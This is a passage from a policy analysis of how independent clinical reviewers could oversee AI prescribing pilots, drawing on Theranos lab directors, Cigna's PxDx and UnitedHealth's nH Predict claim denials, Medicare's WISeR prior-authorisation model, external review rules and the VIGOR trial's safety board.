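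*Oregon ER doctors win a 'David and Goliath' battle* (Olgin, 2026) reports that a group of emergency physicians in Eugene, Oregon, invoked SB 951 to oppose a national staffing firm's attempt to take over their contract to work in local hospitals, and won. That is encouraging, but the Eugene physicians were an established local group acting together, and a contractor who reviews renewals alone from home has much less bargaining power.

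In September 2026, Democratic members of Congress introduced a bill, HR 10444, that would extend Oregon's approach nationwide with fewer exceptions. Private litigants, state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission could all sue under it. Its prospects in the current Congress are uncertain, according to Mondaq. Until this bill or a similar one passes, a vendor's physicians have very different protection in different states, even when they review the same program.

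### A clinician whom the law holds responsible

Laws of this kind restrain the company, but federal laboratory law also puts duties on a named individual, the laboratory's director. Every US laboratory that tests patients' samples needs a certificate under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), and its director may well be the company's own employee.

For complex tests, the laboratory director must ensure that the laboratory reports results only when the test system is working properly. The director can delegate tasks but remains responsible for them. One person may direct no more than five laboratories. Since the end of 2024, directors have had to visit each of their laboratories at least once every six months, with at least four months between visits.

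The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which enforces these rules, can revoke a laboratory's certificate. Revocation bars the laboratory's owners and operators from owning or running any laboratory for two years, and "operators" can include the director. The ban can also affect a director's other employers. In *Friendship Family Planning Clinic of Indiana* (2019), the HHS Departmental Appeals Board upheld a two-year revocation of the clinic's certificate because its director, Ulrich Klopfer, was under such a ban. A company therefore has a commercial reason to choose a director with a clean record.

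No rules like those for laboratories apply to a vendor's reviewing physicians, and Utah has promised not to discipline some of Doctronic's named prescribers. If the laboratory rules applied to prescription renewals, one physician would be responsible for the program's overall performance and would have to stop it when it was not working properly.

### Three directors at Theranos

Theranos offered blood tests in Walgreens pharmacies from 2013 to 2016 and claimed to need only a few drops from a fingertip. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, and its president, Ramesh Balwani, went to prison for fraud. The company's own device, the Edison, never ran more than 12 types of test and often failed quality checks. Employees told Holmes and Balwani about these problems at the time, but they dismissed the concerns or blamed something other than the device, according to Judge Jacqueline Nguyen (2025) in *USA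 v. Holmes*, the appeals court opinion affirming their convictions.

Adam Rosendorff became laboratory director in April 2013. *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (Colthurst, Yelovich and Volkar, 2023), the prosecution's filing, gives the fullest account of his tenure and relies heavily on his testimony. He warned Holmes before the launch that the company's own tests were not ready. Over the following year he raised concerns about the Edison with both executives, while they kept pressing to use it on patients. He resigned in November 2014 because he felt "pressured to vouch for results" he did not trust.

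Theranos kept using the Edison until the following summer. The previous director's resignation had allowed the company to look for a less demanding one, and it hired Balwani's dermatologist, Sunil Dhawan. Dhawan had the same legal duties as his predecessor, but he visited the laboratory twice and worked for Theranos for about ten hours that year. Two visits would satisfy even today's stricter rule if they were at least four months apart.

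CMS inspected the laboratory in late 2015 and found that its failings put patients in "immediate jeopardy". CMS's *Proposed Sanctions* (2016), a letter to Dhawan, Holmes and Balwani, lists the requirements for a laboratory director among those Theranos had not met. Theranos replied that its former directors no longer held any position there. CMS answered that it would still hold Dhawan responsible because he had been director during the inspection.

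CMS proposed to ban the laboratory's director and owner for two years, Dark Daily (2016) reported. It revoked the laboratory's certificate that July but later settled with Theranos. CMS dropped the revocation and cut the fine to $30,000, while Theranos agreed to stay out of the laboratory business for two years, according to The Scientist's *Theranos in Hot Water with CMS*. The automatic ban depends on revocation, so Dhawan presumably escaped it. Whether a director is banned can therefore depend on the company's settlement.

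A third director, Kingshuk Das, had more success. He joined in December 2015 from the University of California, Los Angeles, and reported directly to Holmes. He told her that the Edison was giving women prostate results that only men should have. According to Colthurst and colleagues, she gave him implausible explanations. But he was also preparing the laboratory's formal response to CMS, and his assessment showed that quality control had been poor throughout the Edison's use. Theranos then voided every patient result from the device.

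Das and Rosendorff held the same post under the same boss. The clearest difference is that a regulator was waiting for Das's answer, and the trial judge found that Theranos had not voided the results voluntarily. The comparison is imperfect because Theranos had by then stopped using the Edison and *The Wall Street Journal* had exposed its problems. The company therefore had less to lose by agreeing with its director.

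Holmes's lawyers also used the director's legal duty in her defence, arguing that federal rules made Rosendorff ultimately responsible for patients' results, so Holmes could not have intended to defraud anyone. They questioned him for four days, portraying him as incompetent and as already looking for another job. The jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the charges involving patients, and it is unclear from the verdict whether the argument about Rosendorff's duty helped. After a harmful renewal, a vendor could similarly argue that a licensed physician had approved it, so a personal duty can expose the physician to blame for a product that only the company can change.

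### Protection for speaking up

Holmes also threatened to sue Rosendorff and two other employees in 2015, when she suspected them of talking to a reporter. American law gives some protection to people in their position. The False Claims Act, a federal law against defrauding the government, forbids employers to retaliate against workers who try to stop false bills to programs such as Medicare. The act applies more clearly to a laboratory that charges Medicare for worthless tests than to Doctronic, whose patients pay the $4 themselves, although a pharmacy could still bill Medicare for an improper prescription.

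California's Labor Code goes further by protecting employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law, whether to a government agency or to a manager. But a reviewer who thinks the program renews lisinopril too readily may have no violation to report, because a program can follow its approved rules exactly and still be unsafe. Another California statute, which protects physicians who advocate medically appropriate care for their patients, comes closer to covering this kind of clinical disagreement. A court might still have to decide whether reading someone's file for a minute and a half makes that person the reviewer's patient.

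These laws mostly help after the employer has retaliated. The physician must then sue and show why the company acted, while the company claims that the physician was too slow or that it needed fewer reviewers. A contractor who stops getting shifts would find the company's motive especially hard to prove.

### England's two safety officers

England's health service tries to avoid relying on a single clinician inside the company by having two safety standards for health software. Each gives a role to a clinical safety officer, a clinician trained to manage the risks that software poses to patients. Under DCB0129, the manufacturer appoints an officer for as long as it is developing the product. Under DCB0160, the hospital or other organisation that uses the software appoints its own.

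Suppose a hospital bought a program like Doctronic's. The manufacturer's officer might record the risk that the program misses a patient's fainting because it doesn't ask about it. The hospital's officer would know how many of the hospital's patients are frail and could advise against using the program until it asks about fainting. That advice might annoy the manufacturer, which does not pay the hospital's officer. The hospital may have reasons to hurry, such as a waiting list or money it has already spent, but it does not gain from the program's sales.

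The standards are weaker in law than the American laboratory rules. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health and care bodies must currently "have regard to" them, which leaves some room to depart from them. Parliament has since changed the law so that future standards can require compliance (from July 2025) and can apply that requirement to IT suppliers (from February 2026). NHS England, which runs the health service, expects to use these powers when it revises the current standards, which date from 2018.

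That revision is still under way. NHS England began its review in December 2024, partly because of the risks of AI, according to Digital Health's *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* (2024). A public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026. Its questions included whether the standards should apply to medical devices and whether other standards should replace them, HTN reported. NHS England has promised to publish a summary of the responses and its proposed approach.

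There is little firm evidence of how well the officers protect patients. NHS England says organisations have trained and deployed thousands of them and that the standards have been instrumental in finding and reducing risks, but it is describing its own policy and gives no figures for harm prevented. In 2025 it held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers, safety officers and other experts. All of them wanted the standards to remain mandatory, but they consistently described the means of enforcement as insufficient and found gaps in the rules on AI and on monitoring software after its introduction. Because many participants worked within the system, their criticism of its enforcement is more persuasive than their support for keeping it.

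Health workers in England can also take concerns to staff called Freedom to Speak Up guardians. According to NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up*, NHS England has carried out some of the work of the national office that used to support guardians since 1 July 2026, and it expects local organisations to take more responsibility. The document names hospital trusts, primary care organisations, regional care boards and independent providers, but not software manufacturers, so a safety officer who works for a manufacturer may have no guardian to turn to.

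The English model also depends on somebody other than the manufacturer using the software. Doctronic sells renewals directly to patients, so it is both the manufacturer and the health service. If it had to appoint both officers, it would employ both, and much of the benefit of a second clinician would disappear.

### What would protect a vendor's reviewer

A personal legal duty gives a physician grounds for refusal that a manager has to take seriously, and it gives a regulator someone to question. Rosendorff's experience suggests that the duty is of limited use unless the physician can also stop the product. In phase one, a Doctronic reviewer can stop a single renewal. A reviewer who finds that the program keeps ignoring old kidney tests needs the power to stop all its lisinopril renewals until someone investigates. The company could reasonably fear that one overcautious physician would shut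 down its service. To address this, the contract could require two physicians to agree, or end the suspension after a week unless the state extended it.

A physician with that power also needs protection from dismissal, because others might be afraid to use it if the first physician to do so were fired. A vendor must still be able to remove a careless or incompetent reviewer. Nixon Peabody's advice to management companies after the Carbon Health case could be adapted here. The firm suggests that these companies replace a practice's owner only for causes such as gross negligence or the loss of a licence, and let the practice's board or independent physicians choose the successor. For contractors, the rule would have to cover a sharp cut in shifts as well as formal dismissal.

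These protections depend on someone outside the company learning about the disagreement. Doctronic's reviewers currently send their observations to the state through Doctronic's monthly report. Utah could let them write directly to its AI policy office and void any confidentiality term that prevents it. It could also ask to interview each departing reviewer privately. If CMS had interviewed Rosendorff when he resigned, it might have learned about the Edison a year before its inspection.

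Finding a clinician on the patient's side is harder when the vendor sells directly to the public. The pharmacist could serve, but usually sees only the prescription, not the answers it was based on. The physician who first prescribed the lisinopril is probably a better choice. With the patient's permission, Doctronic could send that physician a copy of each renewal and the answers it relied on. Many busy physicians would ignore the message, and some would object only because they would rather see the patient themselves. But a physician who knew that the patient's kidneys were failing could stop the lisinopril, and Doctronic could not harm that physician's career.

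## Insurers' physicians and the patient's right to outside review

American health insurers have employed physicians to check other doctors' treatment decisions for decades, and software now selects many of the claims those physicians review. When one of them signs a denial on medical grounds, the insurer keeps the money. An AI vendor's physician reviewer is in a similar position, except that Doctronic gains from approvals, while insurers usually gain from refusals. Insurers have already faced exposés, lawsuits and legislation, and AI prescribing may face them too. Most insured patients can appeal a refusal to a reviewer who doesn't work for the insurer.

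### Cigna's PxDx

In the autumn of 2021, a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland with persistent bone pain, had a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". One of Cigna's medical directors had signed the denial letter. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported in 2023 that this director had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

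The reporters pieced together the process, known as PxDx (for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), from internal documents and interviews with former employees:

1. Cigna kept a list of tests and procedures, with the diagnoses for which it would pay for each.
2. Software compared incoming claims with the list and marked those that didn't match for denial.
3. The marked claims went to a medical director in batches.
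4. The medical director signed the whole batch electronically, without opening any patient's file.
5. Each patient received a letter with the physician's name on it.

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's physicians denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in all. One physician rejected 121,000 claims in January and February. Reviewing that physician's claims at 96 seconds each, the time Doctronic's $4 fee might buy, would have taken about 3,200 hours. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

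The savings depended on this speed. In a conventional denial, a nurse screens the claim and a physician reads the file. This can cost an insurer a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had simply paid many small claims. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to refuse about 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid and to save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal, which could easily have been less than the cost of reading each file.

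Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving correctly coded claims, and that nobody goes without care because its refusals come after treatment. It also denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team developed PxDx, told the reporters that no doctor or nurse reviewed the PxDx claims. He defended the system, saying that the list included only claims Cigna had a right to refuse.

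Muney may be right about most of the claims, since the reported figures don't show how many denials were wrong. But if his account of the process is accurate, the physicians who signed the denials did nothing to catch the wrong ones. Review by an independent physician would not have helped van Terheyden any more if that physician had signed 50 denials in ten seconds.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The company called the suit baseless and said only a small subset of services goes through PxDx, according to Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*. Judge Dale Drozd later accepted Cigna's argument that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. One of the three was Suzanne Kisting-Leung,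 who had brought the case. Patients who receive a signed denial letter cannot easily find out whether the physician read anything before signing.

Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reported that Drozd let part of the suit proceed. Two named plaintiffs remained after a third withdrew in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties proposed a 29 October deadline for the plaintiffs to apply to represent a wider class of patients. The existing schedule put the trial in November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut, and lawyers in the two cases are questioning Cigna's witnesses jointly.

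### naviHealth's nH Predict

PxDx was used to refuse payment for tests that patients had already had. nH Predict estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital, so a wrong estimate can affect someone who is still in a nursing facility. Its maker, naviHealth, belongs to UnitedHealth, the largest provider of Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the federal government's Medicare insurance.

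The naviHealth program compares each patient with a database of about six million others, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The article also reports that in 2023 naviHealth set a target of keeping patients' stays within 1 percent of the program's projections, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

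Lokken's estate and other families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. Federal law blocked several of the families' claims, but their contract claims survived because UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) describes that ruling and cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The same legal theory might apply to a vendor that promises patients a physician's review but provides only a physician's signature. It would not help a patient who objected that the physician worked for the vendor, unless the vendor had promised independence.

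The court ordered UnitedHealth to disclose whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, how much it expected to save by buying naviHealth, and what its internal AI review board had examined. UnitedHealth must also produce records of how it paid, evaluated and disciplined the medical directors and coordinators who make recommendations on this care. But it can withhold the program's source code, data and medical guidelines, so the families may learn more about the pressure on the reviewers than about the quality of the program's estimates.

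Magistrate Judge Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the families until 31 December 2026 to seek class certification and set a trial-ready date of December 2027. Those dates may slip, because on 1 September she extended the families' deadline for naming experts and asked both sides to propose new dates for the rest, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). She also allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence, which UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026) identifies as the filed-rate doctrine. Under that doctrine, courts generally refuse to second-guess rates that a company has filed with a regulator.

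### A licence or independence?

After the reports about Cigna and UnitedHealth, several legislatures and regulators required a clinician to make the decision, though their requirements for that clinician differ.

| Rule | Who may refuse care as medically unnecessary | What the reviewer must do | Independence from the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1120, from January 2025 | A licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue | Consider the patient's history and circumstances and the treating clinician's recommendation | Not required |
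| Medicare Advantage rules, from January 2024 | A physician or other health professional with relevant expertise | Consider the patient's history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes | Required of one physician on the committee that approves review policies, but not of the reviewer |
| Arizona's HB 2175, from July 2026 | The insurer's medical director | Review each denial individually and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation | The director must use "independent medical judgment" but may be an employee |

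SB 1120 should stop the plans it covers from refusing claims in unread batches. It also forbids insurers to use software that bases a decision solely on data about groups of patients. Texas went further in 2025 and barred the insurers it regulates from using an automated system to make a refusal, even in part. State laws like these generally don't apply to employers that insure their own workers, whose plans cover most Americans with insurance through a job, or to Medicare Advantage. CMS, which runs Medicare, told Medicare Advantage plans in 2024 that they may use an algorithm to help make a decision, but not one that decides from a larger data set instead of the patient's own circumstances.

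None of these rules stops an insurer from choosing and paying the reviewer. Arizona's wording comes closest, but if a medical director read the file and agreed with the software, a regulator would struggle to prove that the director had failed to think independently.

An older federal rule, under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, deals more directly with employment. It bars most private health plans from basing decisions about a reviewer's hiring, pay, promotion or dismissal on how likely that person is to support denials. The rule allows plans to employ reviewers but is meant to remove the employer's means of influence. Utah could adapt it by forbidding Doctronic to base a reviewer's pay or shifts on how often the reviewer agrees with the program. But a company can get much the same result with a permitted measure. Cigna's scorecard, for example, counted cases, so a physician who wanted a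 good score had no time to disagree.

### Medicare pays vendors for refusals

Traditional Medicare rarely required approval before treatment until January 2026, when CMS began a six-year test called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. It covers treatments that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse, including steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. CMS's only partners in the model are six technology companies. Each handles one state (Cohere Health has Texas, for example, and Humata Health has Oklahoma), according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*.

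A doctor who wants to give one of these treatments can ask the state's vendor for approval first. The vendor's software and staff compare the request with Medicare's rules, normally within three days. If the doctor treats the patient without asking, Medicare holds the claim until the vendor has reviewed it.

The vendor earns nothing for an approval. If it refuses a request and the refusal stands, it receives a share of what Medicare would probably have spent. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the parts of the calculation, which combine roughly like this:

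payment = regional benchmark × (1 − WISeR discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is Medicare's average spending in that area on an encounter that includes the treatment, excluding what the patient pays. The discount is the share of claims for the treatment that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, since the vendor shouldn't be paid for savings Medicare would have made anyway. The quality multiplier rises or falls with the vendor's scores for accuracy, timeliness and similar measures. For a treatment with a benchmark of $8,000, a discount of 5 percent and a multiplier of 1, a refusal would earn the vendor $8,000 × 0.95 × 1 × 0.25, or $1,900. When a vendor reviews a claim after treatment, the claim's actual amount replaces the benchmark.

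The vendor therefore has a direct financial interest in its clinicians' refusals. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several safeguards against this. An appropriately licensed clinician must confirm every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and can ask to speak to a clinician with relevant expertise. The vendor gets at most one payment per patient for a given treatment, and none if the doctor later wins approval or appeals successfully. CMS also audits decisions and can reduce a vendor's payments or remove it from the model.

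These safeguards make wrong refusals less profitable, but not necessarily unprofitable. Suppose four out of five wrong refusals of the $8,000 treatment are later reversed, and each reversal costs the vendor $100 in extra work. A wrong refusal would still earn the vendor an average of 0.2 × $1,900 − 0.8 × $100 = $300, while an approval would earn nothing. The quality multiplier could change this, because it applies to all the vendor's payments for the quarter. If CMS's auditors catch enough wrong refusals, the lower multiplier will cost the vendor more than those refusals earned. The clinicians' licences do not change the calculation, and CMS's list does not require them to be independent of the vendor.

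CMS will also exempt doctors from review if they have made at least ten requests and the vendor has approved at least 90 percent of them. The exemption is sensible because it spares careful doctors the paperwork, but it also gives the vendor a reason to keep doctors below 90 percent, since it earns nothing from refusing an exempt doctor's request.

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared use of the targeted treatments in the six states and the rest of the country before and after the launch, in a research letter described in HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). In the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0 percent relative to the earlier level, and the other targeted treatments by 19.5 percent. Services that didn't need approval showed no significant change, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot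 shrinks service use amid public backlash*, so the approval requirement probably caused the fall. But Neprash said the researchers could not yet tell whether the lost care had been wasteful or necessary.

Some of it was probably wasteful. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes had risen so fast that federal inspectors warned of fraud, and these products accounted for most of the spending on treatments covered by the model. But *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, by the health policy research organisation KFF, attributes most of the growth to higher prices, which prior approval does not directly affect. KFF therefore expected only modest savings in the first year.

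Other patients appear to have waited for ordinary care. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, had been driving two and a half hours every quarter for a spinal injection. In early 2026, he spent ten hours on the road for one injection because nobody had told him he needed approval, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026). A doctor training in urology in Washington State told Fu about several refusals of nerve stimulators for incontinence (*Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*, 2026). Federal and company officials estimated that 62 percent of requests in Texas were approved at the first attempt, according to a *Washington Post* investigation cited in HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. One can't tell whether that rate is too low without knowing how many of the other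 requests deserved approval.

Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre in charge of the model, said it aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care. CMS's records suggest the launch fell short of this aim, because within three months the agency had asked at least four of the six vendors for information or corrective plans over problems such as slow responses and technical failures. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the records by suing the agency, TechTarget reported. In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that CMS should have submitted the model to Congress before starting it. Representative Suzan DelBene of Washington has sponsored a bill to roll it back.

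A random sample of refused requests could show how much of the reduction was waste, but CMS would need clinicians with no stake in the vendors' payments to review the records. The sample would include requests that doctors never resubmitted, because when a doctor gives up after one refusal, the vendor keeps its $1,900 and there is no appeal that might reveal a mistake.

### How external review works

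Van Terheyden appealed within Cigna, where a second medical director upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. But his doctor had found the deficiency through that test. He then asked for external review. A physician at MCMC, a company that supplies independent reviews, read his record and concluded that the test was necessary. Cigna paid the $350 more than seven months after the test.

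The Affordable Care Act gives most people with private insurance the right to outside review. A patient, or someone acting for the patient, such as a doctor, can request it when the insurer's decision involved medical judgement, for example about whether a treatment was necessary or experimental. Patients usually can't use it to seek a treatment that the policy plainly excludes. The patient must normally appeal to the insurer first and then has four months to request outside review. The reviewer has up to 45 days to decide, or 72 hours in urgent cases.

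The reviewer works for an independent review organisation, a company accredited by an outside body. In state-run systems that follow the federal standards, the state or another independent body assigns the organisation at random or in rotation, and neither the insurer nor the patient can choose it. The federal system, which covers many employers' self-funded plans, is weaker because the plan decides which organisations to hire and whether to hire them again. The plan must contract with at least three organisations and rotate cases among them, or use another unbiased method such as random selection, so it can't pick a lenient reviewer for a particular case.

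No insurer, and no trade association of insurers or health care providers, may own or control the review organisation. Neither the organisation nor the reviewer may have a material financial, professional or family tie to the insurer, the patient, the treating doctor, the hospital, or the maker of the drug, device or treatment in dispute. If the same rule applied to AI prescribing, Doctronic's employees could not review its renewals.

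Yet the insurer pays for the review. States may charge the patient up to $25, refundable if the patient wins. In the federal system, the review organisation can't receive any reward that depends on how likely it is to support a denial. Nolla could likewise pay its board-chosen physician a fee that doesn't depend on what the physician decides.

The ruling binds the insurer, which must then pay, although either side may still have other remedies in court. An advisory opinion would have left van Terheyden with his bill.

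If a Medicare Advantage plan rejects a patient's appeal over whether it will cover care, it must send the case to an outside reviewer hired by CMS, even if the patient doesn't ask. A patient whose nursing-home coverage is about to end can request a fast decision from a different outside body. Under WISeR, a doctor can't formally appeal a refusal given in advance. The doctor must first treat the patient, submit a claim that Medicare will deny, and then appeal that denial. Few patients would want to risk being billed for a nerve stimulator to get an appeal.

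### What reversal rates measure

Appeals often succeed. In 2023 Medicare Advantage plans denied 3.2 million requests for approval. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12 percent of the denials, and plans reversed more than 80 percent of those, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. In HealthCare.gov plans, which people buy for themselves, insurers denied about 73 million in-network claims in 2023, and patients appealed fewer than 1 percent of them. Insurers reversed about 44 percent of the appealed denials.

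Most of these reversals are the insurers' own, so they aren't evidence of how outside reviewers decide. By the time a case reaches outside review, insurers have already reversed many of the denials that were easiest to overturn. So a lower reversal rate at that stage would not mean that outside reviewers were more lenient towards insurers.

The 80 percent reversal rate covers only denials that were appealed, so it doesn't show what share of all denials were wrong. Of the 3.2 million Medicare Advantage denials, patients or doctors appealed about 384,000, and plans reversed roughly 307,000 of those and upheld about 77,000. Because nobody appealed the other 2.8 million, the share of wrong denials could lie anywhere between about 10 and 98 percent, even if every reversed denial was wrong and every upheld one was right. A true figure of 30 percent, for example, would fit the published numbers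 if patients and doctors had appealed about 32 percent of the wrong denials and 3 percent of the right ones. That is plausible, since a doctor is more likely to appeal a case that looks winnable. A reversed denial may also have been reasonable when it was made, because the doctor may have sent a missing scan with the appeal.

Patients who appeal are a poor guide to those who don't, which people on both sides of the argument overlook. The "90 percent error rate" often attributed to nH Predict comes from the lawsuit, which alleges that about 90 percent of appealed denials were reversed and that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. On those figures, reversals would account for fewer than 2 in every 1,000 denials. ProPublica reported that in 2023 Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers suggested to Cigna that PxDx was making patients pay for care their policies should cover, if a reversal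 rate of about 80 percent from another type of insurance was any guide. She may have been right, but that rate covers only denials that patients appealed. An insurer's reasoning is equally weak if it treats an uncontested denial as a correct one.

Few patients appeal, because an appeal takes time, a small bill may not be worth the trouble, and people who are ill or recovering from surgery have other priorities. Many don't know that external review exists. Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of patients would appeal a PxDx denial, and Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, told ProPublica that insurers know when patients will "grumble but still write a check".

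### The patient who gets what they asked for

A right to appeal would protect patients using an AI prescribing service even less. Van Terheyden knew something had gone wrong because he received a letter and a bill. A patient whose amlodipine should have been stopped gets the tablets they asked for, and has no reason to complain unless they become ill and suspect the drug.

The patients who did appeal would mostly be those the program had refused. Some of them would be right, and a reviewer could spare them an unnecessary wait. But a company that learned only from these appeals would adjust its program to renew more drugs, and nobody would appeal the renewals it should have refused.

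The rules on insurers' software have the same bias. They let a program approve care by itself but require a clinician to refuse it, which makes sense when the main danger is that patients go without treatment. Doctronic's later phases would follow a similar pattern, with the program issuing renewals and passing doubtful cases to a physician, but many of the dangerous mistakes in prescribing are approvals.

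Utah could still adopt most of the external review process, provided reviews did not depend on patients requesting them. Each month the state could draw a random sample of issued renewals and assign them in rotation to review organisations with no ties to Doctronic. Doctronic would pay a fixed fee per file. If a reviewer found a renewal unsafe, the ruling would bind Doctronic, which would have to contact the patient and arrange for a physician to reconsider the drug.

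## Reviewers whom the sponsor does not control

Utah could model an independent reviewer for its AI prescribing pilots on existing arrangements. American medicine already uses several kinds of reviewer to check people with money or a reputation at stake, and researchers in India have tested a reform of pollution audits in a randomised experiment.

Five questions help to compare these arrangements: who appoints the reviewer, who pays, what the reviewer sees, what the reviewer can stop, and who receives the findings.

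| Reviewer | Who appoints | Who pays | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer can stop | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic's physician, phase one | Apparently Doctronic | Apparently Doctronic | The file the program compiled | One renewal | Doctronic, which reports to the state |
| Data monitoring committee | The drug's maker | The drug's maker | Results for each treatment group during the trial | Nothing directly | The drug's maker |
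| Institutional review board | The research institution, or a company the drug's maker hires | The institution or the drug's maker | The study plan, consent form and reported harms | The whole study | The researchers and institution, and federal agencies after a suspension |
| Medical review officer | The transport employer | The employer | The laboratory's result and the worker's explanation | A positive result | The employer |
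| Physician who declares death | The hospital | The hospital | The patient | The removal of organs | The hospital and the organ recovery team |
| External hospital peer reviewer | The hospital | The hospital | The charts the hospital sends | Nothing directly | A hospital committee |
| Gujarat auditor after the reform | Researchers, at random | A central fund | The plant and its emissions | Nothing directly | The plant and the regulator |

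In most of these rows, an organisation with a stake in the review's result still appoints and pays the reviewer. If the reviewer is credible anyway, the reason must be in another column or in a rule about who may hold the post.

### Data monitoring committees

Doctors in a double-blind trial don't know which patients are taking the drug and which are taking the placebo, so if some of their patients have strokes, they can't tell whether the drug is the cause. A data monitoring committee, usually a few outside physicians and a statistician, can compare the drug and placebo groups while the trial is still running. The sponsor, the company behind the trial, sets up the committee. The committee reviews the unblinded results separately from the trial team and advises the sponsor to continue, change or end the trial, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA Releases Guidance on Data Monitoring Committees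 for Clinical Trial Management* (2024).

The committee's main protection is that it sees how the treatment groups compare while the trial is running, and the sponsor does not. A company that knew its drug was narrowly ahead might be tempted to end the trial early or change what it measured. The FDA's *Guidance for Clinical Trial Sponsors* has a section on the risks of showing sponsors these comparisons.

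The committee has extensive access to trial data but can only advise the sponsor. Federal rules require such a committee only for certain emergency research, according to Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). But a sponsor that ignored advice to stop the trial would have trouble explaining later deaths to a regulator or a jury.

According to King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees*, the FDA's 2024 draft, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials*, puts more emphasis on how committees assess safety during a trial than the 2006 guidance it is meant to replace. Safety is hard to judge apart from benefit. Five extra strokes might be acceptable if a drug also prevented 50 deaths, but not if it only relieved hay fever.

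Committees also have to account for looking at the results more than once. If a useless drug has a 5 percent chance of appearing to work in one analysis, it has about a 14 percent chance of appearing to work in at least one of five analyses spaced through the trial. Committees therefore usually demand stronger evidence early in the trial than at the end.

AI pilots have the same problem. Suppose a program has a one in ten chance of passing Nolla's 95 percent threshold by luck. If it were retested each month on 100 new files, it would have a nearly even chance of passing within six months.

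### The safety board of the VIGOR trial

Merck's painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, was supposed to be easier on the stomach than older drugs. The VIGOR trial compared it with naproxen in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis, and rofecoxib roughly halved serious damage to the digestive tract, according to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*. But 0.5 percent of the patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent on naproxen, as *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports.

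The trial's safety board, a data monitoring committee with five members, had watched the gap between the groups widen but let the trial continue. In 2006 National Public Radio (NPR) investigated why, and a blog post, *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest* (2006), quotes its findings at length. The board told NPR that it could not determine whether rofecoxib was harming the heart or naproxen was protecting it. The uncertainty was real, because the trial had no placebo group. But to explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. Three outside experts told NPR that, in retrospect, the board should have ended the trial early.

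NPR also reported that the board's chair, the rheumatologist Michael Weinblatt, and his wife owned $73,000 of Merck stock when he took the post. Soon after the board's last meeting, while some patients were still taking the trial drugs, he signed a contract to advise Merck for 12 days over two years at $5,000 a day. Weinblatt replied that he had always exercised independent medical judgement, that he believed he had followed the disclosure rules as best he could, and that the board had completed its task before he became an adviser.

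Another member, David Bjorkman, told NPR that he had not spoken for Merck while on the board. After Merck documents suggested otherwise, he checked his records and found that he had given talks for the company in the summer of 1999. He said he had not recalled them. A sponsor that relies on reviewers to disclose their own ties can therefore miss some ties even if everyone is honest.

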